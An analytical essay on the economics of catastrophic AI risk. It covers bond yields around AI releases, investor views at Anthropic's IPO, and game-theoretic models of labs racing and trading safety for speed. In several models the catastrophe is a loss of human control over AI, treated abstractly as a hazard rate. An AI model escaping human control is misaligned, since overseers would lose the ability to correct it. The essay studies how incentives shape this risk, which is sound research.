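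Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how readily people shift their spending from one year to another. *ρ* is their impatience, which includes the chance that they will not be alive. With *ρ* and *g* at 1 per cent and *σ* at 1, the interest rate is 2 per cent. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent, the rate would be 31 per cent. If growth stayed at 1 per cent but everyone saw a 5 per cent chance of extinction each year, the rate would be about 7 per cent.

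Chow and colleagues first made this argument in a forum post in January 2023, when real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They inferred that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Their later paper found that real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth, though expected growth explained at most 27 per cent of the variation. Their evidence on the effect of mortality comes from studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and young people who learned that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the view that people plan less for a future they may not see, but none concerns human extinction.

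Someone who is sure that the world will end in five years also has little reason to bet on higher interest rates, because the bet pays off only if other people become alarmed early enough for the winner to spend the money. It makes more sense to save less and enjoy life, but even a billionaire cannot spend enough to move world interest rates. Rates would move only if millions of ordinary savers changed their behaviour, so they may reflect those savers' opinions more than those of well-informed investors.

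Economists also dispute whether fast growth would raise interest rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings wonderful new products, for example, people may want to save up for them. Chow and colleagues accept that this could keep rates low, but argue that fear of extinction would still raise them. Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), has a model in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

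Yields on US government bonds, the returns that investors get at current prices, have fallen around major AI releases. On the simple theory, news of faster progress should raise long-term yields, whether investors expect prosperity or disaster. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examined 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. It found that yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall came mostly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

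Andrews and Farboodi calculate what this would mean if their simplest model were right. The average release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance investors saw of an extreme outcome (an existential disaster or limitless abundance) by about 0.098 points. It would be strange if investors became less afraid of extinction whenever AI progressed faster than expected. The size of the drop is also hard to believe. If the effects simply added up, 30 releases would have lowered the yearly chance by almost 3 percentage points, so investors must have put it at least that high to begin with.

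Other explanations do not involve extinction. AI might enrich wealthy households that save a lot and so increase the demand for safe bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, favour a more optimistic explanation, in which good news about AI improves the government's expected finances and makes its debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Investors may have expected open models to bring faster growth, or may have thought them more dangerous, and yields would rise in either case. Bond prices seem to contain some information about AI, but so far nobody can infer from them what investors think about extinction.

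### What investors said before Anthropic's share sale

Share prices could still reflect harms that come before extinction. An investor who expects an accident, a scandal or a ban can sell early and survive to profit from it. If serious warning signs are likely to precede a catastrophe, fear of them might lower a dangerous company's value long before it happens. Investors had a chance to show such fear when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

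In September, people inside the company had warned that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity. For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked investors and analysts whether this concerned them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" and said the end of civilisation doesn't necessarily come up in meetings. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, was much more worried about operational or security failures, and gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

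Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. The investor Paul Kedrosky said opinions varied widely, but he also described a financial fear: some investors worried that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their own. These are only four people, and analysts may keep their private fears out of an interview. But all four judged the danger by its effect on revenue, costs or ownership.

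Anthropic's IPO filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). According to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the filing's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The law requires a company to tell investors what might harm their investment, so the filing says that models may develop too fast for adequate safety measures and that this "could adversely affect our business" (quoted in Ortutay). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing gives little space to the risks for everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

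Despite warning of existential risks to humanity in its prospectus, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The shares closed their first day 17 per cent higher.

This is what we would expect if private returns don't reflect the danger, but it is weak evidence. The warnings weren't new, so the price may already have reflected them, and nobody knows what investors would have paid for an equally profitable but harmless company. Even someone who thought extinction quite likely could have bought the shares, since keeping the money in a bank would have been no safer. The interviews are more revealing because they concern reasons. Malek's answer suggests that investors will punish a company for failures like CrowdStrike's, which cost money and leave surviving customers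 who can complain, and Singh's suggests that they may reward a company for being frightening.

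## How does a race for profit affect speed and risk?

In Grace's example, a developer has less reason to stop when a rival is close behind. The danger in that example is fixed, but a company under pressure can also make its product more dangerous by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much care developers choose to take. Many later models of AI races extend it.

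In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of capability, and then chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

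The outcome also depends on two other numbers, enmity (*e*) and maximum capability (μ). Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it does not care who builds the AI to 1 if it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But if it would have won anyway, which has a chance of 1/*n*, it is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when:

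s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | All teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
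| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Having more teams, or more enmity between them, makes a disaster more likely. Less obviously, so does giving teams more information about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

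There are exceptions. Extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams but 1.3 per cent for five. This is because only weak teams gamble, and a weak team rarely beats four others. When both enmity and μ are low, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

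This model does not include money. A company that cares only about its own profits, and would earn nothing if a rival won, has an enmity of 1, and so does a government that would find an enemy's victory as bad as a disaster.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, model a race in which the companies agree in advance that the winner will give away part of its profits. If the winner gives half to good causes, and the companies value that money at 60 per cent of money they keep, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. If all the companies also know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.5, the leader's safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The companies are still as selfish as before, but they have less to gain by beating each other. This works only if every company signs the agreement and expects the winner to honour it.

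### Three labs and one prize

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include time, so it cannot be used to estimate how much sooner a race would bring dangerous technology. The economist Li Gan (2026) presents a model that does include time in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

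Each lab divides its computing power, or compute, between research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. In the baseline the shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a lab that slows down has more of it for the later stages. Halving the share for research on more capable models to 25 per cent therefore lengthens the takeoff period by only about four months.

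The catastrophe in this model is a loss of human control over AI, which would not necessarily kill everyone. Part of the hazard comes from using a powerful AI system, and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the baseline rate cuts all later hazard by almost two-thirds. A delay leaves people exposed to existing systems for longer, but in the baseline this matters less than the extra time researchers get to learn before each new system arrives.

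The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, which gives a probability of 75 per cent. If every lab took one month longer, *H* would fall by about 0.083 and the probability to about 73 per cent. Gan calls this reduction in *H* the value of a month, *V*, and expresses it as 8.3 per cent.

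If humanity survives, every lab has some value whoever wins the race, and the winner also gets a prize, which Gan describes as commercial leadership. A lab that waits a month reduces its chance of winning that prize, though arriving early doesn't guarantee it. A lab a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one-third if all three are level.

Suppose one of *N* labs waits a month while the others carry on. Each lab produces one *N*th of the total hazard, so *H* falls by *V*/*N*. This makes all *N* labs safer, but the lab that waited counts only the benefit to itself. Similarly, a lab that speeds up counts only one *N*th of the harm it does to the industry.

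The lab bears the whole cost of waiting, which has two parts. Its income arrives a month later, which costs it *r*, the monthly discount rate. It is also less likely to win the prize, which costs it *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*. Here *k* measures how strongly the contest depends on arrival time, and *p* is the prize's share of the total value of the industry. The lab waits only if:

V/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)p/N

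Multiplying both sides by *N* gives:

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. With *r* at 0.25 per cent a month, *k* at 0.075 and *p* at 0.5, the hurdle for three labs is:

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

Gan rounds this to 8.3 per cent. Ordinary discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, each lab's disregard for the other two for 0.50, and the prize for 7.5. With these numbers, waiting a month lowers a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces its expected value by 2.5 per cent.

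If a common rule set the same pace for every lab, no lab would gain or lose ground by waiting, and the industry would take into account the harm to all its members. It would then accept another month of delay whenever *V* was at least *r*, or 0.25 per cent, a threshold 33 times lower than that of a racing lab.

### How fast the labs go

Each lab in the model slows down until another month is no longer worth the wait. Gan's main results are:

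| | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
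| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Under the common rule, the labs almost stop capability research and let safety knowledge build up for nearly six years. This is the best pace for the labs' owners, not for society. Gan does not count the harm to everyone else, which would favor an even slower pace, or the benefits to customers, which would favor a faster one.

A six-year delay may also be unrealistic. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American development halted. If the labs can delay for at most a year, even the best common rule leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

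The results for two, four and five labs assume that the total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs, so risk rises only because the labs compete harder. If each new lab adds its own hazard, each lab may do less research, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

The risk rises both because the prize rewards speed and because each lab ignores most of the harm its research does to the industry. The share due to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. If the prize stops rewarding speed first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If each lab first counts all of that harm, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The prize's average share across the two orders is 65 per cent. The order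 matters because the two causes strengthen each other. A lab finds the prize more tempting when it ignores most of the harm.

One lab slowing down alone would achieve much less than the common rule. If one of the three adopts the rule's slow pace, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. Even if all three promised to go slowly, each would gain by breaking its promise. The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, does not limit speed, so in Gan's model the race continues.

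Open publication works better in theory. If every lab published its findings on capability immediately, none could get ahead, and each would share fully in the danger its own research created. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. In practice, a lab could publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

Devoting more compute to safety reduces the risk, but the race undoes part of the benefit. If every lab had to devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety instead of 5, the labs would feel able to race harder and put the other 75 per cent into capability research. The risk would fall to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if the labs devoted the same amount to safety under a common rule.

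### How much comes from the assumptions?

The 75 per cent risk from racing is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, which gave it "for the sake of example" and said it was "highly uncertain" about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is. The 18 months and the number of labs come from the same example. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead, a common rule still reduces it to about 4 per cent, but removing the contest first closes only 69 per cent of the gap. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the gap, so the harm that labs ignore matters slightly more.

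The research share of 50 per cent is also an input, and a reasonable one judging by figures in a companion paper. According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, while Anthropic spent about 60 per cent in 2025.

The more serious problem is that Gan chooses *k*, the number that determines how much a head start is worth, to make the labs want to spend exactly 50 per cent on research, rather than measuring it. A month's delay is worth 8.3 per cent at that pace. Discounting and the ignored harm explain only 0.75 percentage points of this, so Gan attributes the other 7.5 to the contest. Any other motive for going fast would also be counted in *k*. If the labs hurried because their founders wanted to cure cancer, or to be succeeded by machines,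 Gan would still attribute their hurry to a commercial prize.

The method also assumes that the labs believe in the danger, because a lab acts on its own estimate of the risk. If the full-speed risk were 10 per cent, a month at the baseline pace would be worth only 0.63 per cent. This is below 0.75 per cent, so the labs would use more than half their compute for research even without a prize. No value of *k* fits the baseline if the risk is below about 11.8 per cent. Many AI researchers put the risk at around 5 or 10 per cent, and if a lab's leaders agree, a contest is not needed to explain its speed. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 per cent is mostly above 11.8 per cent.

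The baseline doesn't fit a short takeoff either. If the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of *k* makes the labs choose 50 per cent, and some published forecasts have a median as short as nine months. If Gan keeps *k* at 0.075 and shortens the period to nine months, the labs still race, putting 95 per cent of their compute into capability research, and the risk is 77 per cent.

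The labs in Gan's model also choose a research share once and keep to it. Real companies can change their minds, which matters for whether growing danger would deter them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms choose their speed at every moment.

### The prize and ordinary income

The labs in Gan's model earn nothing from serving customers and receive their whole payoff at the end, so the model can't show whether current sales make a lab more or less careful. But it does distinguish between value that every surviving lab keeps and a prize that only one can win. If the prize falls from half of the industry's value to a quarter, and *k* stays the same, the labs cut their research share from 50 to 8.4 per cent and the risk falls from 75 to 49 per cent.

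This suggests that competing for a prize is more dangerous than earning ordinary income. A company that expects a good income whoever comes first has less to gain by hurrying and something to lose in a catastrophe. Serving customers also uses compute that could otherwise go to research. The AI Futures Project would use this effect by requiring labs to spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70 per cent, on outside customers.

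Anthropic seems to care more about research than about immediate income. According to the companion paper's reading of Anthropic's IPO filing, at most 27 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 served paying customers, although demand has historically exceeded its capacity. In the filing, Anthropic describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that it values using compute for research more than the revenue the same compute could earn, partly because it wants to stay ahead of rivals. Anthropic roughly estimates that safety received about 6 per cent of its research compute in a single week.

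These figures fit a contest for a prize, but also a company that invests in better products to sell later, or one that does research because it believes in the work. Gan probably understates the importance of income. In the model, compute grows at the same rate whatever the labs earn. Real companies use their revenue to buy chips and to persuade investors to pay for more, so income that slows a lab down this month could speed it up next year.

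### More money and more companies

Whether giving AI labs more money increases the danger depends on how quickly safety becomes harder as AI becomes more capable, according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023). In the paper's model, companies buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a company's chance of winning, but may also make its system harder to keep safe.

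Three numbers decide the result. α is how strongly safety responds to compute, β is how strongly performance does, and θ is how much harder safety gets as performance improves. If a company multiplies its spending on both by *c*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of:

c^(α − θβ)

If α and β are both 0.5 and a company doubles all its inputs, its odds of avoiding a disaster improve by about 19 per cent when θ is 0.5 and worsen by about 29 per cent when θ is 2. More expensive compute therefore makes identical companies safer only when θ is greater than α/β, and nobody knows whether it is for advanced AI.

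Jensen and colleagues also consider what happens when only one company gets cheap compute, citing OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example. A very large discount makes a disaster unlikely, because the company gets so far ahead that it has room to be careful. A small discount can make a disaster more likely, even if the favoured company is somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals, since the rivals may cut corners to keep up. Investors who back the most careful lab could therefore unintentionally increase the overall risk.

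These results come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, not from a general proof. The benefit of a very large discount also depends on assuming that the prize is the same however good the winner's AI is. A company that wanted the most powerful AI for its own sake might use its cheap compute to go faster.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, hold the industry's total resources constant and divide them among more firms. In their model, the firms then spend more of the total on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Gan reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which each new lab brings its own compute. However, the two results are not independent evidence, because both models assume that coming first is very valuable.

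Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, above which companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose, for example, that a safe AGI would be worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe would cost every firm 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent. The expected value of winning is then 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20. But a firm that stays out while others race has an expected loss of 60. If joining gives it a one-in-four chance of winning and leaves the risk unchanged, its expected loss is only 50, so it joins. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms carry on "because other firms are racing."

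The effect of extra money on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but with few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm can afford more safety work as well as more speed. With many firms, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about one company acting alone. They argue that if it can convince its rivals that it will go more slowly and spend more on safety, they should slow down too. In Gan's model with three labs, a slight slowdown by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps anyway, and makes them speed up if it is worth less.

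## Do rivals slow down when the danger grows?

In Gan's model, labs slow down as the danger grows, because a month's delay is worth more to them when it removes more risk. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues instead that if a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, its size has no effect on when they deploy. Tan writes mostly about the United States and China, but his algebra applies just as well to two companies.

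Suppose an AI system is worth *V* if it works as intended, which has probability *p*. Deploying it costs *I*. If it fails, each company suffers damage *D*, whichever of them deployed it. The company that deploys is the leader, and the other, the follower, gets a share *S* of the system's value. Their expected payoffs are:

leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

A company would rather lead than follow when the leader's payoff is higher. The expected damage, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same for both, so it cancels out of the comparison. The companies deploy as soon as *V* reaches:

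V = I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × p)

Suppose two companies are each worth $900 billion and can deploy a system that costs $90 billion. The system has a 90 per cent chance of working, in which case the follower gains nothing, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys both companies. The companies will deploy it once it is worth $100 billion. If it is worth $150 billion, the leader expects to lose $45 billion and the follower $90 billion, so each company would rather deploy at an expected loss than let its rival deploy first.

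A company without rivals would wait until the system was worth $200 billion, enough to cover both the cost and the expected damage to itself. Tan calls the range between $100 billion and $200 billion the "suicide region". It widens as the damage grows:

| | Damage of $900 billion each | Damage of $1.8 trillion each |
|---|---|---|
| Value at which rivals deploy | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Value at which a company without rivals would deploy | $200 billion | $300 billion |
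| Value at which the two companies together break even | $300 billion | $500 billion |

The damage cancels out because Tan assumes that if a company waits, its rival deploys at once with the same chance of failure. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, a company that waited would lose nothing, and the deployment threshold would rise with the damage. Tan thinks nuclear deterrence works this way, because a state that holds back from a first strike can expect peace to continue, but he sees no comparable peace in a race to AGI.

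The damage also cancels only if both companies' systems are equally dangerous. If a company thinks its own system has a 90 per cent chance of working and its rival's only 85 per cent, getting there first reduces the damage it expects by $45 billion. Its threshold falls from $100 billion to $50 billion, or to zero if the damage doubles. People who are very afraid of AI may therefore have the most reason to hurry, if they trust themselves more than their rivals. But a company that thought its rival was safer would become more willing to wait as the damage grew.

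Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, would slow the race. A warning shot might convince companies that *D* is larger, but *D* has no effect on when they deploy. It would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

### Liability and a shared prize

One way to change them is to make the leader pay a penalty, *P*, if its system fails. The follower does not pay it, so it doesn't cancel. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the companies deploy when *V* reaches:

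V = (I + (1 − p)P) ÷ p

The penalty must be 2*D*, or $1.8 trillion, to raise this to $300 billion, where the two companies together break even. The leader would still expect to lose money at that point, but no more than if it let its rival go first.

No company worth $900 billion could pay $1.8 trillion. Tan accepts that such a penalty is impossible in practice, but argues that a smaller one would still help, especially against disasters that people survive. He suggests that companies post collateral in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. By the same algebra, $180 billion in collateral would deter a company as well as the $1.8 trillion penalty, because the company would be certain to lose the collateral but would pay the penalty only one time in ten.

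The figure of 2*D* is also too low because it counts only the two competitors' losses. The omission is fairly serious if the competitors are the United States and China, and huge if they are two companies, because the figure then excludes almost everyone a catastrophe would harm.

Tan's other remedy is for the companies to share the system's value. If the follower gets a third, they wait until the system is worth $300 billion, as they would with the full penalty. If they split the value equally, neither gains anything by going first. The damage still cancels out when a company compares going first with going second, but coming second is no longer so bad. The share the follower needs grows with the danger, and with ten times the damage it would be about 48 per cent.

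A windfall clause would have a similar effect, although it sends part of the winner's profits to good causes instead of to the loser. Bova and colleagues find that companies are more willing to sign one when the race is more dangerous. They suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company gives anything up alone. In their model, companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. Enforcement is harder, since a company that had won the race might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

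### Companies that can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can see each other's capabilities and change their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no hazard as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing means going at full speed, and pacing means advancing at speed *g*, exactly on the threshold.

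A firm's profit rises at a rate *a* as its own capability grows and falls at a lower rate *b* as its rival's grows. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at *a* − *b* a year. If both pace, it grows at only *g*(*a* − *b*) a year, but without any hazard.

Suppose that two tied firms are on the threshold and that the hazard beyond it is constant, at *h* a year. With a discount rate of *r*, each firm's future profits, in multiples of its current yearly profit, are worth:

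pacing: 1 ÷ (r − g(a − b))

racing: 1 ÷ (r + h − (a − b))

The hazard works like an addition to the discount rate, because a firm may not survive to earn its later profits. Pacing is worth more when:

h > (1 − g)(a − b)

If *g* is 0.5 and *a* − *b* is 0.06, this limit is 3 per cent a year. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, pacing is worth about 14.3 years of current profit. Racing is worth 20 years at a hazard of 1 per cent, but only 11.1 at a hazard of 5 per cent.

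This comparison shows which path the firms would choose together. What each does on its own depends on the equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour. According to the paper's main theorem, pacing is an equilibrium if *h* is at least (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), and racing is an equilibrium if *h* is at most (1 − *g*)*a*. When the hazard varies with the distance beyond the threshold, *h* is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

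With *a* at 0.10 and *b* at 0.04, the firms race if the hazard is below 3 per cent. Between 3 and 5 per cent, they may race or pace. Above 5 per cent, pacing is the only equilibrium. The upper limit depends on *a* alone because a firm that slows down alone gives up growth from its own capability but still loses as much to its rival's progress. Between the limits, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither will slow down if it expects the other to race.

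Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits fall to 1.2 and 2 per cent.

So greater danger can deter firms in this model, but the result assumes they start near the threshold. If they are already well beyond it, they have to pause while safety research catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. By the model's formulas, two tied firms facing a 6 per cent hazard would race if catching up took more than about 4.8 years, even though 6 per cent is above both limits. The longest wait they would accept rises to 8.6 years at a 20 per cent hazard but falls to 7 years at 50 per cent, because they would probably not survive a longer one.

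A low annual hazard can also lead to disaster. At 2 per cent a year, firms race indefinitely, and the chance of disaster reaches about 50 per cent after 35 years. They accept this because they count only their own profits. If they also counted everyone else's losses, they would start to slow down at a much lower hazard.

### When the cost of a catastrophe matters

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows more simply when a shared harm affects behaviour. In its model, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI carefully or accelerate. The winner gets a benefit, *A*, and the loser gets a smaller one, *B*. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm, *c*, which represents the risks of uncontrollable AGI, misuse and war.

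Suppose that *A* is 100 and *B* is 20, and that a country that accelerates alone has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Its expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 60 | 44 − c |
| Accelerate | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If *c* is below 16, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both were careful. If *c* is above 16, they face a coordination game, in which each does best by copying its rival. Both can then be careful, but both can also accelerate if neither trusts the other. In general, the switch between the two games happens when *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *x* is a careful country's chance of beating one that accelerates.

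Tan's cancellation appears in the column where the rival accelerates, because both payoffs there include *c*. Accelerating is therefore better by 16 however large *c* is. When the rival is careful, the cost arises only if the country accelerates, so a high enough cost deters it from doing so. Tan makes much the same distinction in his reply to the paper. He says the paper describes the choice before a race begins, while his model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate.

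The hazard would also cancel out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* if one firm were certain to race whatever happened, because the other firm could not make the racing firm's technology safer by slowing down. High hazards rule out racing in that model because a firm that found itself ahead would do better to slow down, so a threat to race regardless is not credible.

Abraham and colleagues also let countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Careful development can then survive even when *c* is low, because each country fears that cheating now will make the other accelerate in every later round. This works only if both countries do better in the meantime when both are careful than when both accelerate, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain in which to punish cheating.

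Other researchers also see room for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, like Tan, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, but conclude that states face a trust problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

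### What rivals cannot see

AI companies often have more capable models in their laboratories than on the market. An extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore assumes that a firm sees its rival's new capabilities only after a delay. A firm that is supposed to be pacing can then race in secret and keep the lead it builds, even if its rival later starts racing too. When the hazard is between the two limits, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay is short enough.

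With the figures used above and a hazard of 4 per cent, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 9.3 years, so a few months of secrecy would make no difference. But at 3.1 per cent, just above the lower limit, the longest workable delay is about nine months. It is also shorter when the industry moves faster. If every yearly rate in the example were ten times as high, the 9.3 years would shrink to 11 months. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the actual delay.

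*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies how trust and transparency work together. It quotes Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a slowdown if their rivals joined in. In one version of the paper's model, stopping is permanent, and each firm fears its rival is the type that will never stop.

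Better information does not always help in this version. In the paper's illustrative example, each firm sees only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes three years on average to reach the other firm, both may stop at once, though they may also race. If it takes one year, they always race, because the faster news reduces what a firm loses by racing until it sees its rival stop. If it takes six months, stopping first can be worthwhile, because the firm can expect its rival to follow soon enough.

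More trust has a clearer benefit. With a six-month delay, if each firm thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop, the chance that two willing firms race for ever is at most 0.7 per cent.

Tan expects monitoring to calm the early part of a race, when everyone can see that nobody is close to AGI. But he worries that it could cause a sprint near the end, because a company that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system first.

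### Does a pause make anyone safer?

In the main model of *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing more advanced technology, so it ends when both firms stop. A higher hazard then makes them stop sooner. Fudenberg and Koh also discuss a danger that remains after development stops. Stopping now only prevents it from growing, and a firm stops if the proportional gain in profit from further progress is no more than:

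growth of hazard ÷ (discount rate + hazard)

Suppose another year of progress would raise a firm's profit by 6 per cent and the yearly hazard by 1 percentage point, and that the discount rate is 10 per cent. If the hazard is already 2 per cent, the formula puts the profit gain needed to justify continuing at 8.3 per cent, so the firm stops. If the hazard is already 15 per cent, the gain needed is only 4 per cent, so the firm carries on. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. Tan also finds a case in which greater danger fails to restrain competitors, but for a different reason. In Fudenberg and Koh's case, the firms carry on because they have less of a future to protect.

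Whether AI is like this depends on where the danger comes from. A pause would greatly reduce the risk of training a system too powerful to control, but it would do much less about dangerous models that people have already downloaded.

### What the strong claim has to assume

The strong claim that even a very great danger would not stop the race depends on the assumption that each company expects its rivals to continue regardless of what it does. This is plausible if companies cannot see each other's work, if they deeply distrust each other, or if the winner can take control before anyone has time to respond. It is less plausible over several years of visible progress, when a company can slow down a little and watch how the others respond.

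A very large prize for coming first makes the claim more plausible, but in Tan's model the damage cancels even if the follower gets a fair share. The size of that share determines how early the companies deploy. Coming second in AI is currently worth a great deal, since OpenAI and Anthropic both earn many billions of dollars a year. A proponent therefore has to explain why AGI would leave the loser with almost nothing.

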